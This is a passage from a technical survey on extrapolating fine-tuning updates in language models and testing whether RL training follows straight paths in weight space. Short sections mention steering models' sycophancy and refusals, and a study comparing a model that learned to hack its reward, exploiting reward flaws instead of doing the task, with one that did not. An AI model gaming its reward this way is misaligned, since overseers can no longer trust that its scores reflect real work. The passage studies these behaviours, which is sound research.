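Zheng and colleagues suspected that longer training teaches a model more of this bias, which would explain why the 20% model extrapolated better than the 40% one. To test this, they trained a model first on the pairs in which the preferred answer was longer by the widest margin. After 20% of the steps, this biased model wrote 748 tokens per answer and had a reward of 5.05, compared with 4.37 for a model trained on randomly chosen pairs. But extrapolation raised the biased model's reward only to 5.11, while the other model reached 6.08. After 40% of the steps, extrapolating the biased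 model didn't help.

They then changed the training settings of the 20% run:

| Change to the 20% run | Reward, trained | Best α | Reward, extrapolated | Answer length, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.37 | 2.5 | 6.08 | 567 |
| Two passes over the data | 4.93 | 0.3 | 5.06 | 362 |
| Three passes | 4.47 | None helped | – | – |
| Learning rate doubled | 5.20 | 0.5 | 5.54 | 495 |
| Learning rate quadrupled | 5.33 | 0.4 | 5.52 | 434 |
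| AdaGrad optimiser | 3.42 | 15.0 | 6.25 | 603 |
| RMSprop optimiser | 4.88 | 0.4 | 5.08 | 381 |

Training with more passes or a higher learning rate improved the trained model but made the extrapolated one worse. AdaGrad, which hardly improved the model during training, gave the best result after extrapolation.

The final rewards after extrapolation range from 5.06 to 6.25, and the different lengths of the updates can't explain this spread. All these runs started from the same checkpoint, so if their updates pointed the same way, extrapolation would lead to the same best point on the same line, and the final rewards would match. The direction must therefore differ between runs, and in these experiments gentler training produced better directions.

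Zheng and colleagues' proposal that length bias degrades the update direction is less certain. The eight extrapolated models trained without the artificial bias rank in almost the same order by reward as by length. Answers averaged 362 tokens for the model with the lowest reward and 603 for the one with the highest. Perhaps good updates also make answers more thorough, or perhaps the reward model scores longer answers higher. The length-controlled win rate suggests that both are true. For the 20% model, extrapolation raised it by 8.4 points, compared with 14.2 for the raw win rate.

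### Choosing α with a proxy

The researchers picked the α for ExPO that maximised a reward model's score, so extrapolation may have raised that score without improving the models' answers.

ExPO's search sets only one number, which leaves little room to overfit 1,000 prompts, and the gains also appeared on other prompts with other judges. But those judges weren't independent of the training, because GPT-4 labelled the UltraFeedback pairs and versions of GPT-4 judged both benchmarks. If GPT-4 has an idiosyncratic preference, DPO can learn it from the labels, extrapolation can amplify it, and the result will score as an improvement on both benchmarks.

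The evidence is weaker for other preference algorithms. Zheng and colleagues extrapolated fourteen models that another group had trained with seven such algorithms, and thirteen improved, by between 0.02 and 0.71 reward points. They chose α and measured these gains using the same prompts and reward model. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so the smallest gains are weak evidence of improvement.

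Scores on tests with known right answers don't depend on taste. These tests can also reveal an alignment tax, a loss of other abilities during preference training. Extrapolation made this loss worse in most cases. DPO had made the partly trained models better at TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and worse at GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Extrapolation moved both scores further in the same directions.

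In the earlier version's results, TruthfulQA scores rose for all twelve released models, while scores on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, rose for six and fell for six. Llama 3 8B, which had the largest gain on MT-Bench, fell from 67.3% to 59.6% on GSM8K. Tulu 2 70B, which had the largest length-controlled gain, fell from 62.6% to 59.4%. Zephyr 7B alpha rose from 14.0% to 28.3%. Zheng and colleagues caution that TruthfulQA and GSM8K format their prompts differently from the chat benchmarks, which may account for some of the changes.

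### Extrapolating the outputs instead of the weights

An ability may decline under extrapolation because of curvature in the network or because it conflicts with the training objective. Extrapolating the outputs directly helps separate these causes, because it doesn't change the weights.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, inserted one extra layer at the start of an SFT model and trained only that layer with DPO. They ran each prompt through the model with and without the new layer, which gives two sets of scores for the next token. They then combined the scores:

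s_trained + α(s_trained − s_start)

This has the same form as weight-space extrapolation, but the final scores are exactly linear in α.

Extrapolating the ideal RLHF or DPO model's log-probabilities by α is equivalent to training with a weaker penalty, β/(1 + α) instead of β, because it changes the model's factor of exp(r/β) to exp((1 + α)r/β). At α = 1, the penalty is half as strong. The match is only approximate in practice because the method combines scores one token at a time.

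The researchers tested two larger models on GSM8K and, with another language model as judge, on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Here α = −1 is the SFT model:

| Model and test | α = −1 | α = −0.5 | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | 3.6% | 14.0% | 24.4% | 29.8% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | 3.1% | 12.2% | 20.5% | 22.0% | 20.9% |
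| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 57.0% | 60.1% | 60.7% | 57.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard | 8.3% | 30.5% | 45.1% | 50.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | 5.4% | 14.2% | 25.7% | 30.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 82.2% | 77.8% | 72.7% | 69.0% | 65.5% |

For both models, extrapolation raised the share of answers that the judge preferred but reduced accuracy in mathematics. The Qwen model also got worse at follow-up questions, with its MT-Bench score on them falling from 6.70 at α = 0 to 5.58 at α = 1. A failed first-order approximation in the weights can't have caused these declines, because the token scores are linear by construction. Some of the harm from extrapolation therefore seems to come from pursuing the preference objective further, and would occur even in a perfectly linear network.

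The Llama model's mathematics score keeps rising from the SFT model to the trained model, then falls when the update is scaled further, so testing blends of the two models would not have revealed the decline.

### Pairs that did not extrapolate

ExPO failed outright on some pairs of models, and the failures correspond to different premises of the first-order argument.

Extrapolating from a pre-trained model through an SFT model usually gave no improvement. Sometimes the extrapolated model collapsed and had trouble producing the marker that ends an answer, or produced formatting markers by mistake. SFT violates the assumption that the update is small. It typically uses a higher learning rate and more steps than preference training, and it teaches the model a new chat format. In the Zephyr family, Zheng and colleagues measured a weight change of 0.988 from SFT and 0.036 from DPO. Extrapolating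 the SFT update by 0.1 would therefore move the weights about nine times as far as extrapolating the DPO update by its best α.

The slope may also be wrong for SFT updates. When Xu and colleagues scaled SFT updates on mathematics, the better models were between the starting model and the trained one. If the same is true here, even a very short step past the trained model would make the model worse.

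Storm-7B, trained with three rounds of DPO, collapsed at an α of only 0.1. Zheng and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted the reward model used in its training, which would break the premise that training stops before the alignment score peaks. A negative slope could show up as only a mild decline, so a collapse after a tenth of an update suggests very strong curvature as well.

The model trained with three passes over the data probably overshot less severely. Its reward was 4.47, down from 4.93 after two passes, so further training was already lowering the score on new prompts. The researchers think its update had become too long for the approximation to hold, but an update direction that no longer increased reward would explain the failure just as well.

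In the failure with two separately trained models, the premise of a steady rise from θ0 to θ1 does not hold. The difference between such models may reflect many unrelated choices of data and settings, so there is no particular reason to expect that moving along it will help. Models derived from different base models are even less promising, because Frankle and colleagues mostly got useless results even when they blended copies of one network that had been separated at the start of training.

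### Subtracting two opposed updates

Two separately trained models can still give a useful direction if they share a starting point and differ in one controlled way. Fierro and Roger relied on this in 2025 for contrastive weight steering. They fine-tuned one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, and subtracted the two:

w = θ+ − θ− = Δθ+ − Δθ−

They then added a multiple of w to the original model, or to another model fine-tuned from it. Subtracting w instead weakens the behaviour.

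The researchers instructed the model to behave in a certain way while it answered simple questions, then removed the instruction and trained the model on the answers. They did the same for the opposite behaviour. Both fine-tuned models therefore also learn features unrelated to the behaviour, such as the style and format of the answers. Suppose the first update changes the behaviour by 0.3 and the style by 0.5, and the second changes the behaviour by −0.3 and the style by 0.5. Tripling the first update alone would change the style by 1.5. Subtracting the second update from the first leaves a change of 0.6 in behaviour and none in style, so we can scale the difference without affecting the style, as long as the effects stay linear.

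ExPO has no such control. If DPO makes answers both better and longer, scaling its update amplifies both.

Fierro and Roger compared their method with activation steering, which leaves the weights alone and adds a fixed vector to the network's internal values as it runs. They tested several behaviours:

- Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. On questions unlike the training data, weight steering worked better, especially at changing the content of the answer as well as its tone. It also helped after training on a toy arithmetic task in which the user always suggested the right answer, when the users in the test always suggested a wrong one.
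- Choosing unethical actions. Weight steering carried over better to multiple-choice questions that the model answered directly. When the model reasoned first, activation steering produced more answers that contradicted the reasoning.
- Refusing harmful requests. The researchers trained a model never to refuse mathematics questions, then asked it harmful questions written in the style of mathematics problems. Weight steering restored refusals, while activation steering based on the same refusal data did not. Simply mixing refusal examples into the training also worked surprisingly well.

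These results suggest that a scaled weight difference can change a behaviour in situations very different from those used to create the difference. However, the researchers compared it with only one kind of activation steering and checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests. The limited testing matters most at high strength, because any unwanted change that survives the subtraction grows along with the behaviour, and multiple-choice tests can't detect some of the failures seen with ExPO, such as answers that never end.

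### Moving along a trade-off in code

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (May 2026) applies a similar subtraction to reinforcement learning. Its models wrote programs for competition problems, where a slow program can pass small tests but time out on large ones. The researchers trained models from one SFT checkpoint with six versions of the reward. The loosest used only tests with inputs shorter than 100 characters, and the strictest used all the tests.

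With a stricter reward, fewer programs ran out of time or memory, but more gave wrong answers on hard problems. The share of hard problems solved barely changed. Because a slow program may also contain a mistake, the researchers gave the slow ones a hundred times as long to run and had a language model judge those that still didn't finish. They reclassified 5% to 32% of these failures as wrong programs, but the trade-off remained.

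On the line through two of these models, α = −1 is the model trained with the looser reward and α = 0 is the one trained with the stricter reward. The flat solve rate mentioned earlier, from α = −1.5 to 0.5, is for a 32-billion-parameter model that could run Python code. At more extreme values, the solve rate fell because many answers no longer contained a readable program. In most of these cases, the model had reached its token limit before finishing.

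The stable range varied with the model and the setting. It was narrower for a 7-billion-parameter model, especially on the looser side, where most answers were unreadable below α = −2. Among the 32-billion-parameter models, the pattern was clearest when the model worked in a terminal. Results were noisier and deteriorated sooner when the model had to reason without tools.

The solve rate stayed flat, so extrapolation mostly replaced one kind of failure with another. This can still be useful to someone who cares more about speed than about wrong answers. On the 141 medium and hard problems that both the strict model and the model extrapolated to α = 1 solved, the extrapolated model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27), and 1.30 times as fast where the strict model's program took more than a second. But α = 1 is well past the stable range in the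 Python setting, and the comparison leaves out every problem that extrapolation caused the model to fail.

Results on individual problems vary a lot with α, even though the average stays flat. The models solved 24.4% of the hard problems at every α tested, 28.5% at none, and the other 47.2% at only some values. Because the extrapolated models solve different problems, combining several can solve more than any one alone. With 250 attempts per problem, the best group of five improved the solve rate by 3.3% over the best single model. The researchers chose that group using the same problems they tested it on, so this figure is optimistic. On newer problems, groups chosen in advance helped only when the models had enough attempts.

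Extrapolation helped less with a second pair of models. One was better at solving problems on the first attempt, and the other was better when it had many attempts. Blending the two produced a smooth trade-off between these strengths, but extrapolating beyond them added only modest gains.

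## Whether reinforcement learning follows straight paths, and why

The experiments so far used only the weights from the start and end of training. If the weights move steadily in one direction in between, extrapolating the update should give roughly the model that more training would have produced. In 2026, two groups checked whether the weights move this way by following RLVR runs checkpoint by checkpoint, and both reported very straight paths. But some of their results would also appear if the weights had followed a random walk.

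### Measuring each weight against a straight line

Wang and colleagues used R² to score how well a straight line fits each weight's path. (Their paper first appeared as *Not All Steps Are Informative*, and some later work cites it under that title.) The formula is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared gaps between the weight and the line) / (sum of squared gaps between the weight and its average)

If a weight has the values 0, 3, 4, 5 and 8 at five evenly spaced checkpoints, its R² is 0.95. If the values are 0, 4, 2, 6 and 3, its R² is 0.32. A weight can have a high R² without moving gradually. One that stays still for half of training, jumps once and then stays still again has an R² of 0.75.

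The researchers left out weights that never changed. They covered twelve RLVR runs, with models from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters and three RL algorithms (GRPO, REINFORCE++ and GSPO), and one SFT run for comparison. These are some of the results:

| Run | Weights: median R² | Weights with R² above 0.7 | Tokens: median R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GRPO | 0.845 | 79.4% | 0.831 |
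| Same, learning rate raised tenfold | 0.835 | 76.2% | 0.783 |
| Same, plain gradient descent instead of AdamW | 0.810 | 73.4% | 0.768 |
| Same, REINFORCE++ instead of GRPO | 0.732 | 70.7% | 0.758 |
| Qwen3-8B, no SFT beforehand | 0.868 | 82.4% | 0.829 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction following | 0.811 | 77.7% | 0.826 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSPO | 0.750 | 70.2% | 0.781 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SFT | 0.426 | 25.9% | 0.344 |

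The other five RLVR runs gave similar results, and the pattern held in nearly every part of the network. The main exception was the normalisation layers, whose weights moved much less steadily.

The contrast with SFT is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues say the SFT and RLVR models have the same base, but their full results list a different base for the SFT model, which was trained on school mathematics with a learning rate of 0.001, a thousand times the usual rate in their RLVR runs. The difference could therefore come from the base model, the data, the learning rate or the type of training.

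The last column of the table covers the model's outputs. The researchers had each base model write 64 solutions to each of a set of competition problems, then kept those texts fixed. At every checkpoint they computed the log-probability of each token given the text before it, and fitted a line to those values too. Fixing the texts matters because otherwise both the text and its probabilities would change between checkpoints.

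Words that organise an argument, such as "wait" and "but", became steadily more likely over training, while "earlier" and "alternatively" became less likely, also steadily. The probabilities of tokens inside calculations hardly changed. In general, the more a token's log-probability changed, the straighter its path was, though a smaller group of tokens changed a lot without following a line.

### The explanations that Wang and colleagues rejected

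Wang and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that small updates explain the straight paths. Weights that changed by more than 5% of their value still had an average R² above 0.7. And when they raised the learning rate tenfold, the median R² fell only from 0.845 to 0.835.

R² doesn't depend on how far a weight moves. For example, multiplying the values 0, 3, 4, 5 and 8 by ten leaves R² at 0.95. The higher learning rate could therefore lower R² only by changing the shape of the path, for instance by moving the weights to a region where the gradient points in a different direction. That didn't happen, so the straightness isn't confined to the smallest learning rates.

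They also ruled out the optimiser as the cause. AdamW averages recent gradients, which might smooth an irregular path, but the median R² was still 0.810 with plain gradient descent and no averaging. Straight paths also don't require earlier SFT, which might leave a model in an unusually flat region. The Qwen3-8B run started from the base model, with no SFT, and had the highest median R² of all.

### Noise as the proposed cause

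Wang and colleagues attribute the straight paths to noise in the training signal. GRPO and similar algorithms score only the final answer and give every token in a solution the same credit. A correct step gets a penalty if a later mistake spoils the answer, and a wrong step gets a reward if the model recovers. On this account, these errors mostly cancel over many solutions, leaving a push towards the patterns that appear most often in successful ones. Rare patterns are too hard to pick out from the noise, so training keeps reinforcing the same common patterns and the weights keep moving in the same direction.

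The most direct test would remove the noise from RLVR by working out how much each token helped, but this would require generating far too many extra solutions. The researchers instead added noise to SFT in two ways. In the first, they flipped the sign of the loss on randomly chosen tokens, so that training made those tokens less likely. In the second, they cut each answer at a random point and sometimes flipped the sign for everything before the cut. The median R² rose from 0.426 to 0.582 with the first kind of noise and to 0.568 with the second. As they increased the token noise, R² rose to a peak and then fell.

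These results are consistent with the noise account, but adding noise closed less than half the gap to the typical RLVR run. The noise may also have worked by slowing training down. If we flip 40% of the signs, the average gradient shrinks to a fifth of its size, because 60% of the tokens push one way and 40% push the other. Suppose a weight follows 1 − e^(−10t), where t runs from 0 to 1 over training, so that it approaches its final value quickly and then levels off. Its R² is 0.48. At a fifth of the speed, it follows 1 − e^(−2t) and its R² is 0.94, because training ends before it levels off. We could separate the two explanations by running SFT without noise at a lower learning rate.

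### What Theorem 1 proves

Wang and colleagues support their account with a theorem about a simplified form of GRPO, which has no clipping (GRPO's limit on how much one update can change an answer's probability) and no KL penalty. In slightly different notation, it is

‖g(θ) − √(p/(1 − p)) · v‖ ≤ (S + 2m) · d/σ + 2CL · d²/σ

The left side is the gap between the training gradient g at the current weights and a multiple of a fixed vector, v. If the right side is small compared with that multiple of v, the gradient always points in nearly the same direction and the weights move in a nearly straight line. The terms are:

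- v is the average "score" of the correct answers at the start of training. An answer's score is the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction that makes the answer more likely.
- p is the share of answers that are currently correct, and σ = √(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation of the reward.
- d is the distance between the current weights and the starting weights.
- S measures how much the scores of correct answers vary at the start, in the direction where they vary most.
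- m limits how much any answer's score can change per unit of distance.
- L is the length of the longest score at the start.
- C limits the second-order error in predicting how the answers' probabilities change as the weights move.

At the start, d is zero and the gradient is exactly √(p/(1 − p)) · v. Suppose v has length 1, p is 0.5, S is 4, m is 0.5, L is 3 and C is 7. The fixed part of the gradient then has length 1. At d = 0.01, the bound is 0.11, so the gradient is within 11% of the fixed part. At d = 0.1, the bound is 1.84, which would allow the gradient to point in the opposite direction.

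The multiplier √(p/(1 − p)) sets the speed. It rises from 0.5 to 2 as the success rate p goes from 20% to 80%, which Wang and colleagues consider a moderate range. R² is not very sensitive to this change in speed. A weight that moves in one direction and steadily accelerates to four times its initial speed still has an R² of 0.98.

The theorem appears to conflict with the experiments, because its bound is useful only when d is small, and Wang and colleagues argue that small updates are not the main cause of the straight paths. Both can be right, because d has to be small compared with the distance over which the scores change. The experiments measured movement as a percentage of each weight's value, or raised the learning rate, neither of which determines S or m. Even their longest updates may have been short by the theorem's standard. In that case, the experiments rejected only a cruder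 version of the small-update explanation than the one the theorem relies on. If the updates were too long, the theorem doesn't explain why those runs were straight.

Wang and colleagues assume the lazy regime and cite Malladi and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuning often stays in it. But those experiments used short classification tasks, and several failed the test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail in very long runs. They also expect that changing the mix of prompts during training would produce a series of straight segments rather than one line.

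The theorem also leaves out the noise it is meant to explain. Here g is the exact gradient, averaged over every possible prompt and answer, while real training estimates it from a small sample. The only kind of variation in the bound, S, makes it looser. Under the same assumption, the average SFT gradient on a fixed set of answers can change by at most m · d, so the theorem gives no reason to expect straighter paths from RL than from SFT. It does show that the expected gradient keeps its direction near the starting model, but the evidence for the noise explanation comes from the SFT experiment.

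### Why the outputs stay linear

Even if every weight moves in a straight line, we might not expect the outputs to do the same. Consider a layer that multiplies its input x by a table of weights W. Training changes the weights, and it also changes the input, because earlier layers are training too. If both move at a constant rate, the layer's output after time t is

(W + ΔW·t)(x + Δx·t) = Wx + (ΔW·x + W·Δx)·t + ΔW·Δx·t²

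The last term grows with the square of time, so the output is not linear, but Wang and colleagues measured each term in a representative layer and found this one negligible. Most of the change in the output came from W·Δx, the effect of the changed input, which accumulates small adjustments from all the earlier layers.

The squared term is negligible because the changes are small. Suppose W is 2, x is 3 and training changes each by 1%. The linear terms add 0.12 to the output and the squared term adds 0.0006, or 0.5% as much. If training changed each by 50%, the linear terms would add 6 and the squared term 1.5, or 25% as much. The small size of the changes therefore helps to explain why the outputs move in straight lines when the weights do, whatever causes the weights to move that way.

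Even if one layer is nearly linear, the whole network may not be, because small departures from linearity accumulate. If each of 30 layers multiplies its input by 1.01, the output grows by 35%, but adding the 30 separate changes gives only 30%. Networks also contain nonlinear operations. The researchers say the same derivation applies to attention layers, but attention also converts scores into proportions, which is not a linear step. The measured log-probabilities are better evidence because they include the effects of every layer.

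### One direction for each tensor

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, looked for straight paths in whole weight tensors, the tables of weights that make up the network. They trained three Qwen models with GRPO on competition mathematics for 500 steps and saved a checkpoint at every step. Subtracting the starting weights from each checkpoint gave 500 updates for every tensor. They then used singular value decomposition to find each tensor's rank-1 direction, the single direction that accounts for the largest share of the updates' total squared length. The coefficient c(t) measures how far the update at step t extends in that direction.

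The rank-1 direction is compatible with the nearly full rank of RL updates described in earlier sections. That earlier rank counts the independent patterns inside one update, while the rank-1 direction describes how a tensor moves over time. A tensor can move back and forth along a single direction even when that direction is a full-rank matrix.

Wei and colleagues report three findings about these directions:

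- Replacing every tensor's update with its rank-1 part preserved nearly all the improvement in mathematics, throughout training and in all three models.
- The coefficient grew almost in proportion to the training step. A straight line fitted it with an R² above 0.98 for most tensors.
- In one example tensor from the 14th layer of the smallest model, the first direction held 81.4% of the variance in the top five. The other four held 18.6%, and their coefficients were more erratic.

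They interpret the first direction as the useful signal and the others mostly as noise. They also contrast their R² of 0.98 with the 0.7 threshold used by Wang and colleagues, and describe the rank-1 coefficient as the more regular quantity.

### What a random walk would look like

A random walk is a useful baseline for these results. At each step, the weights move in a random direction, independent of earlier steps. The comparison in the rest of this section is our own. Except where we name a source, we calculated the random-walk figures for an idealised walk with many steps, in a space with far more dimensions than steps.

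Random walks can look straight. Suppose a walk takes three steps of length 1, each at right angles to the others, so its positions are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). One direction accounts for 84% of the total squared distance from the start. The positions' coordinates along that direction are 0.74, 1.33 and 1.66, and a linear fit against step number has an R² of 0.97. Each position includes all the earlier steps, so the positions resemble one another even though the steps are at right angles.

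Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the general case. They measured each position from the walk's average position, and proved that the first direction then holds 6/π² of the variance, or about 61%. Wei and colleagues measured from the starting weights, so their baseline is different. In a high-dimensional space, random steps are almost perpendicular to one another, so two positions overlap only through the steps they share. With t running from 0 to 1 over the walk, the coefficients then follow sin(πt/2), sin(3πt/2), sin(5πt/2) and so on, and the k-th direction holds

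8 / (π²(2k − 1)²)

of the total. For the first direction, this is 81% of everything and 84% of the top five. Its coefficient, sin(πt/2), fits a straight line with an R² of 0.96.

| Measurement | Driftless random walk | RLVR | SFT run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First direction's share of the top five | 84% | 81.4% in one tensor | – |
| R² of the first coefficient | 0.96 | Above 0.98 for most tensors | – |
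| R² of individual weights | About 0.44 | Medians of 0.73 to 0.87 | Median of 0.43 |
| Weights with R² above 0.7 | About 26% | 70% to 82% | 25.9% |

The example tensor is therefore slightly less concentrated than a random walk with no preferred direction, so its 81.4% is not evidence of a straight path. The coefficient's R² of 0.98 is a little above the baseline. A random walk with a steady drift would reach 0.98 if the drift accounted for about 30% of the squared length of the final update. Optimiser momentum may also raise the R², since Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that it concentrates a short walk in its first few directions. The R² of 0.98 therefore suggests some steady movement, but much less than a value so close to 1 would seem to imply.

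Other measurements by Wei and colleagues also fit this picture. For the smallest model, they measured the cosine of the angle between each real update and its rank-1 part (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The average cosine rose from 0.50 at step 100 to a peak of 0.91 near step 400. For a driftless walk of 500 steps, the cosines at steps 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 are 0.62, 0.84, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.90, so the peak is also at step 400.

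They also estimated the direction from the first 75 steps alone and compared it with later updates. The cosine fell from 0.72 at step 100 to 0.35 at step 500, whereas on a straight path it would have stayed high. A random walk without drift gives 0.78 and 0.35 at the same steps.

A line fitted to the first 75 steps predicts that the length of the update grows nearly fivefold between steps 100 and 500. The ratio of predicted to real length rose from 1.26 to 2.70 over that period, so the real length grew by a factor of only about 2.2 or 2.3. A random walk's distance from its start grows with the square root of the number of steps, which gives a factor of 2.24. Most of the movement in weight space in that run therefore looks random.

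Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, reached a similar conclusion about the rank of single updates. Fine-tuning updates scored only slightly below random matrices of the same shape on measures that count directions, but far below them on stable rank, which gives more weight to the strongest directions. This concentration wasn't specific to alignment. Training on scrambled text produced the most concentrated update, and in one model DPO produced the same update when half of the preference labels were swapped at random. Comparison with random matrices alone would not have revealed this, so Altaf also recommends comparing alignment training with similar training that has no alignment content.

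### The evidence that remains

The results for individual weights are more convincing. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, found that fitting a time trend to a trendless random walk gives an R² of around 0.44 however long the series is, and that the usual statistical tests are strongly biased towards finding a trend. The median R² values for RLVR are far above this level, and about three times as many weights exceed 0.7 as would in a trendless random walk.

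The same baseline applies to the log-probabilities, because if the outputs respond almost linearly to the weights, a driftless walk in the weights produces a driftless walk in each token's log-probability. The RLVR medians for tokens were between 0.73 and 0.84, so they also pass this test.

The SFT run, by contrast, is very close to the baseline on both measures for weights. This doesn't prove that SFT moves at random, since a weight that converges quickly and levels off can have a similar R². But it changes how we read the noise experiment, because pure noise would produce an R² of about 0.44. This may be why R² fell again at high noise levels.

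Two of the supporting observations by Wang and colleagues are weaker than they seem, because both select weights or tokens that moved a long way. Even in a random walk without drift, the paths that end farthest from their start look straightest. In such a walk, a weight that ends half a standard deviation from its start has an R² of roughly 0.3, while one that ends two standard deviations away has an R² of roughly 0.85. So neither the high R² among weights that changed by more than 5% nor the finding that tokens with larger changes follow straighter paths rules out random movement.

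Leaving out weights that never changed may have a similar effect. If the checkpoints were rounded, rounding would have erased many small movements, and the remaining weights would look straighter than the whole set. This probably can't explain the whole gap between 0.44 and 0.8, but we can't tell how much it contributes without applying the same rounding to simulated walks.

Training length may partly explain why the weights moved steadily in one group's experiments but appeared to wander in the other's. A steady drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random movement grows only with the square root of that number, so longer runs should look straighter. Wei and colleagues trained for 500 steps, and Wang and colleagues used checkpoints from a run of at least 1,200. The datasets and settings also differed, so this is only a guess.

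A slow drift can be invisible in single steps. Wang and colleagues found that individual gradients had a correlation below 0.03 with the main direction of movement. If every step has length 1 and a component of 0.03 in a useful direction, then after 1,000 steps the useful movement adds up to 30, while the random movement adds up to only about 32 because most of it cancels. The low correlation doesn't show that such a drift exists, though, because each step in a driftless walk of 1,000 steps also has a correlation of about 0.03 with the total.

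The rank-1 models are accurate, and a random walk would not be expected to make a model better at mathematics, so the direction that Wei and colleagues found must contain at least part of what the model learned. Other directions may contain some of it too. They estimated the direction from the whole run, so it points towards the later, better checkpoints. A rank-1 model from early in training is therefore close to a blend of the starting model and a late one, and such blends often perform well. The DARE experiments also showed that a model can keep its performance after very large changes to its update.

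Comparing two training runs avoids some of the problems with a theoretical baseline. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares a model that learned to hack its reward, exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task, with one that didn't. For each model, it measures how similar the strongest direction of the update at step 20 is to the strongest direction at step 80. The similarity was consistently lower in the model that hacked its reward, both on average and in the worst layer. Random movement would affect both runs, so the difference suggests that the stability of the direction reflects what a model is learning.

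Forecasts are a stronger test of the path itself, because the past steps of a random walk without drift don't help predict which direction it will go next. Both groups used early checkpoints to build models that performed about as well as later checkpoints, at least over moderate distances. This is hard to explain unless training has some lasting direction, even if that direction accounts for only a small part of the distance the weights travel.

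## Forecasting later checkpoints from early ones

A forecast uses only the early part of a training run, so it can't take its direction from the later checkpoints it tries to predict. It can succeed in two ways. The predicted weights may be close to the weights that real training reaches, which would support path linearity. Or the predicted model may perform as well as the real one, which only requires the score to keep rising along the early direction. Most published tests measure performance.

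### Extending a line through two checkpoints

Wang and colleagues used the simplest method. They took the weights W at two training steps, t0 and t1, and continued the line to a later step t′:

W(t′) = W(t0) + [(t′ − t0)/(t1 − t0)] · [W(t1) − W(t0)]

If t0 is the start of training, this is the usual θ1 + αΔθ with α = t′/t1 − 1. The target step t′ determines α here, whereas ExPO searches for it.

The researchers tested this on a public RLVR run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. When they extrapolated from the checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, accuracy rose until the target step reached about 900 (α = 2), then fell. The real run was still improving at that point, from 34.9% at step 800 to 38.3% at step 1,200. Linear extrapolation was therefore useful for about 600 steps past step 300, twice the distance already trained.

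A simple model suggests why extrapolation fails later. In this model, every training step adds the same small drift plus a random movement. Extrapolating from step N to step T multiplies both by T/N. That is correct for the drift, but real random movement grows only by √(T/N). The extrapolated model therefore has √(T/N) times as much random movement as the real one, or about 1.7 times as much when extrapolating from step 300 to step 900.

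Wang and colleagues recommend placing t1 at the end of the available training and t0 about 20% to 30% of the way through, to skip the unstable early steps. They advise choosing the target step using a validation set, because the best value depends on the task.

### Extrapolating the logits

They also applied the formula to the model's logits, the raw scores for each possible next token. This leaves the weights unchanged but requires running two checkpoints for every token.

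Accuracy rose from 41.9% with real training to 44.6% on AIME24, from 31.4% to 33.3% on AIME25, from 88.0% to 89.0% on MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and from 17.9% to 19.8% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The average rose from 44.8% to 46.7%, a relative gain of 4.2%. The LiveCodeBench result is hard to interpret because ordinary RL scores 27% to 29% on that benchmark in the same paper's re-grounding experiments. The two comparisons may use different checkpoints or settings.

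A perfect forecast would have matched real training, but the extrapolated model beat it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the real run deteriorated late on, through overfitting or entropy collapse, in which a model puts nearly all its probability on a single next token at each step and stops exploring alternatives. If so, the extrapolated model did better partly because it continued the earlier improvement and missed the decline.

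### AlphaRL: a line against accuracy

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) proposed AlphaRL in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. For each weight matrix at each early checkpoint, AlphaRL subtracts the starting weights, keeps only the strongest rank-1 component of the difference (a column vector times a row vector), and rescales it to the norm of the full update.

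AlphaRL fits a line relating one of these lists to the checkpoint's accuracy on MATH500, then uses the line to predict the list at a target accuracy. Suppose one entry is 0.2 when accuracy is 60% and 0.3 when accuracy is 65%. The line predicts 0.6 at 80%. This method doesn't assume that training moves at a constant speed, but the engineer has to supply the target, which Cai and colleagues set to 1. Elsewhere in the paper, they measure accuracy relative to the fully trained model. If they did so here too, the forecast used the final score of the run it was meant to replace.

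They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with three RL algorithms and averaged the results over six benchmarks:

| Algorithm | Training used | Checkpoint | With AlphaRL | Full training | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 10% | 40.6% | 46.5% | 53.4% | 46% |
| DAPO | 40% | 46.3% | 53.3% | 53.4% | 99% |
| GRPO | 10% | 39.4% | 43.4% | 51.5% | 33% |
| GRPO | 40% | 45.3% | 49.4% | 51.5% | 66% |
| RLOO | 10% | 39.9% | 43.7% | 50.8% | 35% |
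| RLOO | 40% | 46.4% | 48.5% | 50.8% | 47% |

The last column shows how much of the difference between the checkpoint and the fully trained model was recovered by AlphaRL, according to our calculation. Cai and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 2.5 times that keeps over 96% of the performance, but the checkpoints at 40% of training already had 87% to 91% without any extrapolation. The forecast helps, but how much depends on the algorithm.

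### RELEX: one direction for the whole window

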